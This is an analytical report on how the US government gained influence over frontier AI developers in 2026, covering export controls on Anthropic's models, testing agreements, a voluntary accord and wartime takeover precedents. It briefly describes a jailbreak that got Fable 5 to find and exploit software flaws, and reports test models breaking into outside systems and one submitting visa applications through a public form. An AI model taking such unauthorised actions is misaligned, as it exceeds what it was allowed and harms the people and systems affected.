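Hegseth had better reasons to threaten an order than to issue one. Rozenshtein points out that he didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Because refusal could be a crime, a company that received an order would probably obey under protest and, within days, ask a judge to suspend it. Until the judge ruled, its customers and investors would not know what it could sell or to whom. Baker adds that litigation could expose trade secrets. Issuing an order would also be risky for the government, because a defeat in court would weaken the same threat against every other developer.

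Hegseth's threat did not work on Anthropic, which refused two days later. Its effect on other developers is unknown, because several had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before he made it. The threat also allowed Anthropic to argue that the government was contradicting itself, since an order under the Act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, while the blacklisting treated it as a danger. Judge Rita Lin pointed out this contradiction when she ruled for Anthropic in August, according to AI Central. The two positions are not strictly incompatible, because a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts, but banning that supplier is a strange response to the dependence.

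### What an order cannot secure

An order works best when the government wants more of something that a company already makes and officials can count, such as shells or hours of computing. It is much less suited to obtaining the next frontier model. The Act's priority power excludes contracts of employment, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so researchers could resign. Those who stayed could do the minimum, and testers might not be able to tell a half-hearted retraining job from an honest failure.

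The government would also struggle to hire its own team. In 2021 Baker reported that a new computer science PhD could earn as much as $600,000 a year at a leading technology company, while the Act's special hiring power allowed at most $207,000. If the government had the weights but not the people who made them, it could keep using the model but would fall behind as other developers released better ones.

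A major war might persuade many researchers to help voluntarily, especially if an enemy had attacked first. Baker thinks the Biden administration got good results on COVID-19 vaccines because it agreed on needs with the manufacturers and then used priority orders to clear bottlenecks, including when Merck helped make Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. The same approach would suit frontier AI, because a willing developer would still need chips, electricity and equipment, and priority orders could put it ahead of other buyers.

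## Government power over releases, exports and ownership

A government can control a developer by deciding whether it may release a model and to whom, without ordering anything from it or seizing its property. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, and by about 10 p.m. no customer anywhere could use them. Nearly all the other US government measures on releases that year were voluntary for developers, at least formally.

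### Seven steps of control

The state can take over some of a company's decisions while private investors still own it, which is often called soft nationalization. The steps run roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Step | Decision that moves from company to state |
|---|---|
| Reporting | What to disclose about models and accidents |
| Testing before release | Who judges how dangerous a model is |
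| Early government access | Who gets to use a new model first |
| Limits on users | Which customers, countries or staff may use it |
| Security rules | How to guard the weights, and who may handle them |
| Shareholding | Who gets part of the profits and, if the shares carry votes, part of the strategy |
| Operational direction | What to build, and whom to serve first |

When the government tests a model before release, the company still decides whether to release it, unless a bad result can delay or block the launch. Early access gives officials more than testing does, because they can also use the model for their own work. A security rule that only citizens may handle the weights would limit whom the company can employ.

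The order is only rough. In 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel without a board seat, which gives it less control than restricting whom Intel can sell to would.

### The June executive order

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Edwards (2026) adds in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators see what a model could do for someone who had bypassed them. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent basis in law.

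On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

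The order binds federal agencies, which had 60 days to design the scheme, but not developers. One clause rules out reading that part of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Another leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, so officials did not breach the order when they blocked a model under an older statute ten days later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

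Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before the June releases. In April the company gave an early version of Mythos to 12 partners, and later to about 40 more, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. The administration then approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before the public release.

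Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners, while anyone could use Fable 5. Fable's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

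Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and rents computing to it, told Anthropic about the problem. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call arranged to discuss something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he told Bessent that other developers' models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable on its own initiative or at the White House's request.

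On the morning of 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries also lost access without warning.

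### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave that exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all eight could do it. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

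A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic's "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the company could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence about this jailbreak, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. It doesn't show whether a worse jailbreak would have followed. Officials knew that Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5 and that outsiders had got past some of its protection within days.

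Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply. Anthropic had warned at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible, and many security experts agree. If officials had applied that standard to every company, they would have had to stop every release. One official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they were less capable than Mythos, but that any model at or above its level would need to go through the administration.

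### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it tell a company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Lutnick raised that risk in the letter.

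The department often uses letters of this kind, called "is-informed" letters, to make chip companies get a licence before selling to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

The harder legal problem is what counts as an export. Someone who sends Claude a question over the internet receives an answer, not the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence also concerns named countries,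 so it is a strange basis for a licence requirement covering Canadians.

Charlie Bullock, the lawyer who studied the Defense Production Act's application to AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as protected speech. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but no court is known to have ruled on whether it was lawful. Anthropic still obeyed within five hours because Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties.

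### How the controls ended

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product from hundreds of millions of people. The company wanted officials to have the power to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process, but complained that this order had neither.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected US organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejected harmless coding requests more often than before. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required",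 according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, providing staff and computing capacity for joint research, and working towards a common industry standard. The commitments are voluntary and partly continue older work, but the company announced them on the day the government allowed it to offer its best product again.

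Lutnick wrote in a post that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Less than a month earlier, the executive order had disclaimed any authority to require approval.

OpenAI agreed to restrict a release without being sent a letter. The government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), and on 26 June OpenAI agreed to start with a small group whose names it had given to officials. It described this as a short-term step. Anthropic's experience two weeks earlier would have made the request hard to refuse. One person familiar with the June events told Axios that the events had created a "de-facto licensing regime".

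### The unpublished testing framework

The White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Leading developers agreed to it at a meeting three days later. Most of what is publicly known about the framework comes from people who know about the discussions.

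The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Developers submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and that the company's employees may have only limited access to it during the review. If so, the review would also stop a developer from using the model internally, for example to write code for the next one. Losing it for a month would set back a company that replaces its models every few months.

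Open models appear to be exempt, although some of the models that most worry US officials are Chinese and open. Smaller American developers are unsure whether the exemption helps them. They avoid a delay, but customers may prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of another gap, because any major developer can decline to take part.

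### The White House Accord and incident reporting

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). It calls for four layers of control at each company: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it.

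The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for controlling their models by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and each will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). There is no stated penalty for missing a deadline, though a listed company that misled investors about its compliance could face a fraud claim.

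The language on incidents is tougher. During the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models under test had broken into outside systems. Anthropic then told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up that month, declared that reporting and fixing such incidents was a national-security duty and not voluntary. The declaration is probably not binding. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report an incident.

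Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, spoke as though the rule had not yet been made. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that on 17 October he talked of the government "requiring" developers to address harms, but that the task force was only considering mandatory reporting. The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027. President Biden's 2023 reporting rule, which Trump rescinded, was based on a statute.

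### Government shares in developers

In June 2026 officials held early talks with major AI companies about giving the government some of their shares. Thubron's *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* reports that Trump said "pieces" of the companies could go to the American public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with Trump in 2025.

By July OpenAI was suggesting that it and other leading developers each put 5 per cent of their shares into a public fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Floats Giving 5% Stake To Government*). OpenAI's 5 per cent would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the time. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, and a source said that the administration had not discussed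 a stake with Anthropic. Asked later whether the government might invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered "I might" (CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*), but nobody has agreed to anything binding.

A passive 5 per cent stake would not let the government choose a developer's customers or change its usage policy. It might have a larger effect on regulation, because a government that profits when a company's shares rise has a reason to approve that company's models quickly, and perhaps to treat it more leniently than a rival that gave no shares.

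### Military demand and misuse

Only one of the 2026 measures below came mainly from military demand for AI.

| Measure | Main purpose | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements, May | Finding dangerous abilities | No |
| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Defence against AI-assisted hacking | On agencies only |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, 5 June | Getting frontier models to military and intelligence staff | On agencies only |
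| Export controls, 12–30 June | Keeping hacking abilities from foreign intelligence services | Yes, on Anthropic |
| Testing framework, August | Defence against AI-assisted hacking | No |
| White House Accord, September | Preventing accidents and misuse | No |
| Incident-reporting demand, October | Fixing harm done by models | Officials call it a duty, but have named no penalty |
| Government shares | Sharing profits with the public | Proposal only |

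The memorandum of 5 June directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Like the Pentagon's "any lawful use" policy and its agreements for classified networks, it promotes government use of AI models. The export controls, by contrast, took models away from users and gave the armed forces no extra computing capacity.

The NSA decides which models the June order covers and pressed for the June controls, but it also reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A 30-day review could give it a new hacking tool before anyone else outside the developer has access. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may use them in its own operations.

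Security rules also serve both safety and military purposes, since a stolen model is a hazard and a military loss. A Senate bill would require the NSA to write a guide to protecting model weights and detecting foreign infiltration (ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*). Congress has not passed the bill, and the guide would be only advisory. The only binding rule on staff among the 2026 measures was the ban on Anthropic's foreign employees using its new models. It lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5.

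### Whether this is soft nationalization

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that soft nationalization is "already underway". In its account, a government first gains insight into developers' work, then requires its permission for some releases, and finally ties the companies into classified development and decides how they use their capacity. The first stage is well advanced, and the Fable episode belongs to the second. AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access whatever the written rules require. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) argues that the June order is formally voluntary but creates a lasting system for reviewing models before release.

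The other view is that governments routinely control dangerous products without running the industries that make them. Regulators, for example, approve medicines and certify airliners before companies can sell them. The Congressional Research Service compares covered models to lasers and avionics, which have both civilian and military uses. The trend has also been mixed. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets the September Accord as a turn away from June's government scrutiny and towards self-policing.

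The June controls resemble drug regulation much more in purpose than in procedure. A drug company knows the standard in advance, receives written reasons and can appeal, whereas Anthropic got 90 minutes and a letter without details. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, calls the system that followed a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-sponsors a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. Her bill would probably give the state more formal power than it has now, but developers would at least know the rules.

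Secret and hasty regulation is still some way from nationalization. The government stopped two products for 18 days and influenced the design of a safety filter, but it did not choose Anthropic's next model, set its prices or claim its chips. For now it has something close to a veto over releases of the most capable models. It can exercise that power through requests because companies have seen what happens after a refusal.

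That veto has worked better than the Pentagon's attempt to dictate terms of use. In February Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on military use, accepted the blacklisting and went to court. When the government used the veto in June, Anthropic complied the same day. A government could combine the two powers by holding up a release until the developer accepted its military terms, but there is no public evidence that this happened in June. The Pentagon's blacklist stayed in place after Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic's four commitments mentioned neither disputed limit.

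## State takeovers of private industry in earlier wars

In both world wars, the US government took possession of private companies, usually for a limited time and with most of the old managers still in their jobs. This went further than a veto over releases, which leaves a company in charge of its own business. The takeovers worked fairly well for railways and factories, which did much the same work from one year to the next. They are a poorer guide to how a takeover would work at AI developers, which have to produce a better model every few months.

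### The railways, 1917–1920

The largest takeover, that of the railways, came after the companies failed to coordinate. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, they set up a voluntary board to get military freight moving. The magazine Financial History (2024) reports that the shortage of empty freight cars fell to 33,000 by July, then rose above 148,000 by November. More than 180,000 loaded cars were waiting at East Coast ports, and shippers worsened the shortage by hoarding empty ones.

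Regulation had contributed to the railways' problems. Freight traffic grew by 32 per cent in 1916 but revenue by only 17 per cent, partly because regulators had turned down rate increases, according to Financial History. Antitrust law also discouraged the companies from running their lines as one system. In December 1917 the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, told Congress that voluntary measures would never be enough. It suggested either suspending most antitrust law for the railways or a government takeover.

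President Woodrow Wilson ordered the government to take over the country's railroads on 26 December 1917, under an army spending act of August 1916. The companies still owned their property. The Federal Control Act of March 1918 let the government guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917, and promise to return its property in substantially as good repair as when it was taken. A company that disputed the sum could go to a board of three referees and then to court.

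Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the railways through experienced railway managers, because the government could not direct more than two million workers by itself. He told the managers to put aside loyalty to their own companies. Much of the improvement came from using rival companies' property as one network. One railway in Pennsylvania could move more than five times as much freight between two towns by using its competitors' tracks. The government also held back shipments until it had assurance that someone could unload them promptly.

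By November 1918 the shortage of cars had become a small surplus, according to Financial History. Critics of the takeover, as summarised by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, point to worn-out equipment and a deficit of nearly $1.7 billion, about 5 per cent of the war's total cost to the country. It is also unclear how much of the improvement required a takeover, because the voluntary board had ordered the companies east of Chicago to pool their engines, cars and tracks only a month before Wilson acted.

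The government returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of control. The agency that had run them then began settling accounts, and the government did not abolish it until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

### The telephone and telegraph system, 1918–1919

No comparable breakdown preceded the takeover of the telephone and telegraph companies. Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, had recommended public ownership in his annual reports for years. In June 1918 he warned Congress about spies and the danger of a strike. The president of Western Union, a telegraph company, testified that he saw no need for a takeover, but Wilson supported Burleson and the House passed the measure by 222 votes to 4. According to *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013), Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if there was a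 telegraph strike. There was no strike, but he used the power six days after signing the law.

The Post Office had no experience of running a telephone network, so Burleson ordered all the companies' officers and employees to carry on as before. In October he approved a generous contract with AT&T, the dominant telephone company, that preserved its $8 dividend per share and protected it against losses. From January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. But when the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its undersea cables with Western Union's, Burleson stripped its officers, directors and owners of control.

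Government operation made telephone service more expensive. Burleson introduced installation fees, then raised long-distance and local rates by a total of about $50 million. The system still lost money, and under the contract the government owed AT&T $13 million, of which the company forgave $4 million. In April 1919 a strike spread through New England, and Burleson refused to accept the workers' demands alone as a reason to raise wages. Customers, state regulators and unions turned against government control, which ended on 31 July 1919, exactly a year after it began.

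Burleson had hoped to keep the system. In November 1918, after the fighting had stopped, he drafted an appeal for Congress to buy it and valued AT&T's Bell network at about $1.2 billion (Burleson, 1918, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*). But Congress had limited the takeover to the war and required the government to give up control once a peace treaty took effect.

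Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run communications networks best when the technology is stable and needs little new investment. One year of wartime inflation is weak evidence for their claim about technology. An AT&T vice-president blamed the losses under government control on rates rising later than costs, which could have happened under private management too. Their claim about investment is stronger, because each new telephone needed about $150 of capital and a government can't sell shares to investors willing to risk their money on expansion.

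### Factory seizures and Montgomery Ward

During the Second World War, the US government usually took over companies because of labour disputes. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports more than four dozen takeovers, mostly of firms that made war materials. They began before the United States entered the war. In autumn 1941, the government sent 2,100 soldiers to occupy Air Associates, a New Jersey factory whose president had defied federal mediators. *Time* reported that it was the third such seizure of a defence plant in five months.

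Managers often stayed on after the government seized a plant. In one order, Roosevelt told the secretary of war to let them continue their work "to the maximum degree possible". The government needed the plant to keep producing the same goods, and it could use the seizure to impose a settlement that the owner or the union had refused. Owners could claim compensation for some of their losses from a seizure. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court required the government to pay a mining company about $2,200 for a wage increase imposed during a wartime seizure.

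Montgomery Ward was an unusual target because it was mainly a retailer, with 600 stores and a huge mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to renew a union contract or obey the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that settled wartime labour disputes. The union went on strike in Chicago in April 1944, and President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the government to take over the company's operations there. Avery would not leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out.

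The government gave the company back less than two weeks later. In a Gallup poll, about 60 per cent of Americans said the seizure was a mistake, and Avery had gone on managing much of the business by telephone. In December, after a strike at the company's Detroit stores, Roosevelt seized operations in nine cities. He feared that workers in nearby war plants would join the strike, according to a statement reproduced by The American Presidency Project. This time the government kept control until October 1945.

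The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer did none of these. A district judge agreed, but a divided appeals court held that production included handling and transporting goods. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling after the government returned the property, so it set no precedent. It still shows that wartime judges might read such a law broadly enough to cover a retailer.

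Attorney General Francis Biddle had also used Montgomery Ward's own statements to the government against it. The company had said it was essential to the war effort and had received tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce supplies. An AI developer that asks for electricity or chips on national-security grounds gives officials a similar argument.

### The Manhattan Project

For the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the government paid for new plants, owned them and hired private organisations to run them, so it did not need to seize an existing industry. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

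The Manhattan Project relied on contracts, so the government had no owner to compensate for a takeover, and it carried most of the financial risk. The Army supplied what the contractors could not. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* describes how the Army acquired land, arranged power and water, guarded the sites, screened their workers, and built whole towns in under two years. The project cost about $2 billion and produced the bombs that the United States used in August 1945. At the start of 1947, the Army handed the plants to a civilian agency, which kept using contractors.

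Proposals for a state AI project often cite this precedent. The contracting method could work for government data centres, but frontier developers already have a product, hundreds of millions of users and private investors who fund their next models. In 1942 no company was selling nuclear weapons, and the government was the only likely customer. CSIS also argues that AI relies on known mathematics and model designs, so it needs a large network of firms more than secluded groups of scientists.

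### Britain and the jet engine

Power Jets, which Britain took over in 1944, is a closer match to AI developers because its value lay mainly in a small team of engineers. Frank Whittle, an air force officer, had helped to found it in 1936 to develop his jet engine, and the government later paid for most of the work. Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, wanted the public to own research it had paid for. Under pressure from him, the shareholders sold the company for about £135,500.

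Frank Whittle had suggested nationalising Britain's whole jet industry, but in 1944 Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, nationalised only Whittle's company, Power Jets. It became a state-owned research company, while Rolls-Royce and other private firms went on making engines. The first British jet fighters joined a squadron that July, with engines that Rolls-Royce had developed from Whittle's design, so the takeover can have had little effect on wartime production.

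The damage from the takeover came after the war, when the government merged Power Jets into a state research establishment and stopped it from designing and building new engines. Whittle resigned in 1946, and many of his engineers also left. The state still owned the workshops and drawings but had lost much of the team that could have improved on them.

### Why governments usually chose something milder

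Most American takeovers in the first half of the twentieth century involved labour disputes that threatened military goods or energy, according to the ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952*. The steel seizure of 1952 had the same cause. John L. Blackman's book lists 71 presidential seizures in labour disputes, but he set out to study only those disputes, so his count can't show how common other causes were. In 49 of the 71, the government was enforcing a ruling that someone contested, so a strike and a refusal to obey often occurred together.

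Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon most resembles the cases in which an owner refused to obey. But Avery objected to a union contract and a federal labour board, and neither he nor the railway and telephone companies objected to how the armed forces would use their goods or services. These takeovers therefore offer little evidence of how a government would treat a supplier that objected to a military use.

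In both world wars the government relied far more on orders, priorities and money than on seizure. During the First World War, the War Industries Board ranked contracts, and manufacturers had to fill those rated AA before those rated A. Rockoff notes that this system proved inadequate when the government tried it again in the Second World War. Too many orders received high ratings, so officials began allotting fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium. Giving every military request for AI a priority rating would have the same weakness if there were too few chips to meet them all. The government also paid for most of the new war factories, and private companies ran them.

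A government can do a lot to secure an industry's output without taking it over, as the United States did with electricity. Power shortages held back factories in the First World War. Before the Second, the government surveyed the country's generating capacity, influenced where companies built power plants and made utilities connect their networks. CSIS found that electricity demand rose by 68 per cent between 1939 and 1945 without shortages stalling war production. The government also left the railways with their owners during that war, except for about three weeks when Roosevelt seized them to stop a strike.

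A shortage of computing in wartime could resemble the railway crisis, with each company's data centres full and nobody able to move work to the best site. The Defense Production Act now allows voluntary agreements between competitors, a remedy short of a takeover and much like the one the Interstate Commerce Commission suggested in 1917.

### Old assets and new ones

An AI company owns several kinds of asset, and the older cases fit some of them much better than others.

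| Asset | Who could run it after a takeover | When it would fall behind | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | Its existing operators | After decades | Railways |
| Data centre | Its existing operators | After a few years, as its chips age | Railways and telephones |
| Copy of a model's weights | Any skilled team with enough chips | After months | A factory with a fixed design |
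| Research team | The researchers themselves | Soon after key people left | Power Jets |

A government could run a data centre much as McAdoo ran the railways. The technicians would keep their jobs, and officials would decide whose work ran first. The railways' compensation formula would be harder to reuse, because average income over the previous three years would be too little for a company whose revenue doubled every year. The Federal Control Act addressed part of this problem by letting the president agree a different sum when recent investment made the average plainly unfair.

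Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government with a copy of the weights would no longer depend on the developer's policies, finances or staff. He also warns that models go stale because their training data stops at a certain date. The military can partly solve that by giving the model current reports, as the Maven Smart System does. Making up for an enemy's better model is much harder, and the jump in models' hacking ability between March and December 2026 shows how quickly such a model could appear.

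The government would need researchers to close that gap, and they would be harder to keep than railway workers were. A locomotive driver who left a nationalised railway had few other railways to join, whereas many companies want to hire AI researchers. A major war might persuade some to stay, much as fear of a German bomb drew scientists to the Manhattan Project. Contracts like DuPont's, or AT&T's in 1918, would also help, because staff would keep their employer and colleagues. If the government instead removed a developer's leaders, as it removed Avery, they could start another company and hire their old researchers.

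## When governments would seek direct control of AI developers

Direct control means that officials decide what a developer builds and who may use it, whether or not the state owns the company's shares. A government would need a strong reason to attempt this, because a takeover might drive away the researchers, and the state's model could then be out of date within months. During 2026 the US government blacklisted one developer and gained something close to a veto over releases, but it did not take over any developer. Forecasters disagree about whether it eventually will.

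### A sudden project or a gradual build-up

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, he wrote that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after, and thought a lead of a few months could then decide a war.

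Aschenbrenner compared the change to March 2020, when American officials went within weeks from playing down COVID-19 to shutting down the country and spending more than 10 per cent of GDP. For AI, he thought the shock might be a system that hacks critical infrastructure by itself, or the discovery that China had infiltrated the leading developers. The developers would then merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. His scenario did not require state ownership. It could instead involve a joint venture between the government, the developers and the cloud companies, which might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing.

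The competing forecast is that government control would build up gradually. Officials would add reporting duties, security rules, limits on customers and perhaps board seats as each seemed necessary, and would consider full ownership only if all of these failed. Supporters point out that, unlike nuclear research in 1942, frontier AI is backed by more than $1 trillion of private money and has tens of thousands of people working on it. They also think officials would hesitate to remove the competition that put American companies ahead. The Cairo Review predicts that developers will end up much like arms manufacturers, privately owned but with security clearances, classified work and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

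So far the gradual forecast fits better. By early December 2026 the developers had not merged, and Congress had not approved even the money the Pentagon wanted for its own data centres. Aschenbrenner was right that AI's hacking ability would alarm Washington, but the administration responded with a temporary licence requirement and voluntary testing, and in September it signed an accord that left most monitoring to the companies. His deadline is at least a year away, and his definition is loose enough that a few more classified contracts might satisfy it. A merger of the developers' research teams under government direction would be a clearer test of his forecast.

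The forecast of gradually increasing control has also been wrong in places. Control did not increase steadily, since the licence requirement lasted only 18 days. The Pentagon's harshest measure also pushed a developer out of military work, although the forecast implied that officials would draw it closer.

Some writers say that AI developers have already been nationalized. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalization. By that definition, most of the arms industry is also nationalized, so the term no longer distinguishes government influence over a company from direct control of it.

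### Four triggers

The Cairo Review names four developments that could push Washington to direct AI companies' work or take over the companies. Three of them happened in 2026, at least in a mild form.

| Trigger | Closest event in 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A model crosses a recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning | Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability | Export controls on the next models for up to 18 days, then a voluntary testing scheme |
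| Officials learn too late about a training run, a jump in ability or a release | Anthropic gave Mythos to about 50 organisations outside the approved list and told officials later | Anthropic promised earlier access and faster warnings |
| The military comes to depend on frontier models | Claude was running inside Maven when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Blacklisting and a seven-month move to other suppliers |
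| A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough | None publicly known | None |

None of these events led to a takeover, so a trigger alone seems to justify only the next step up. Military dependence is the most informative case. An essay in the Cairo Review, published after the Pentagon's clash with Anthropic, argues that a dependent state will demand assured access and the right to override a developer's limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already demanded almost exactly that. When Anthropic refused, he could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI. If Anthropic had been the only company with a usable model, he would have had much more reason to carry out his threat of a compulsory order.

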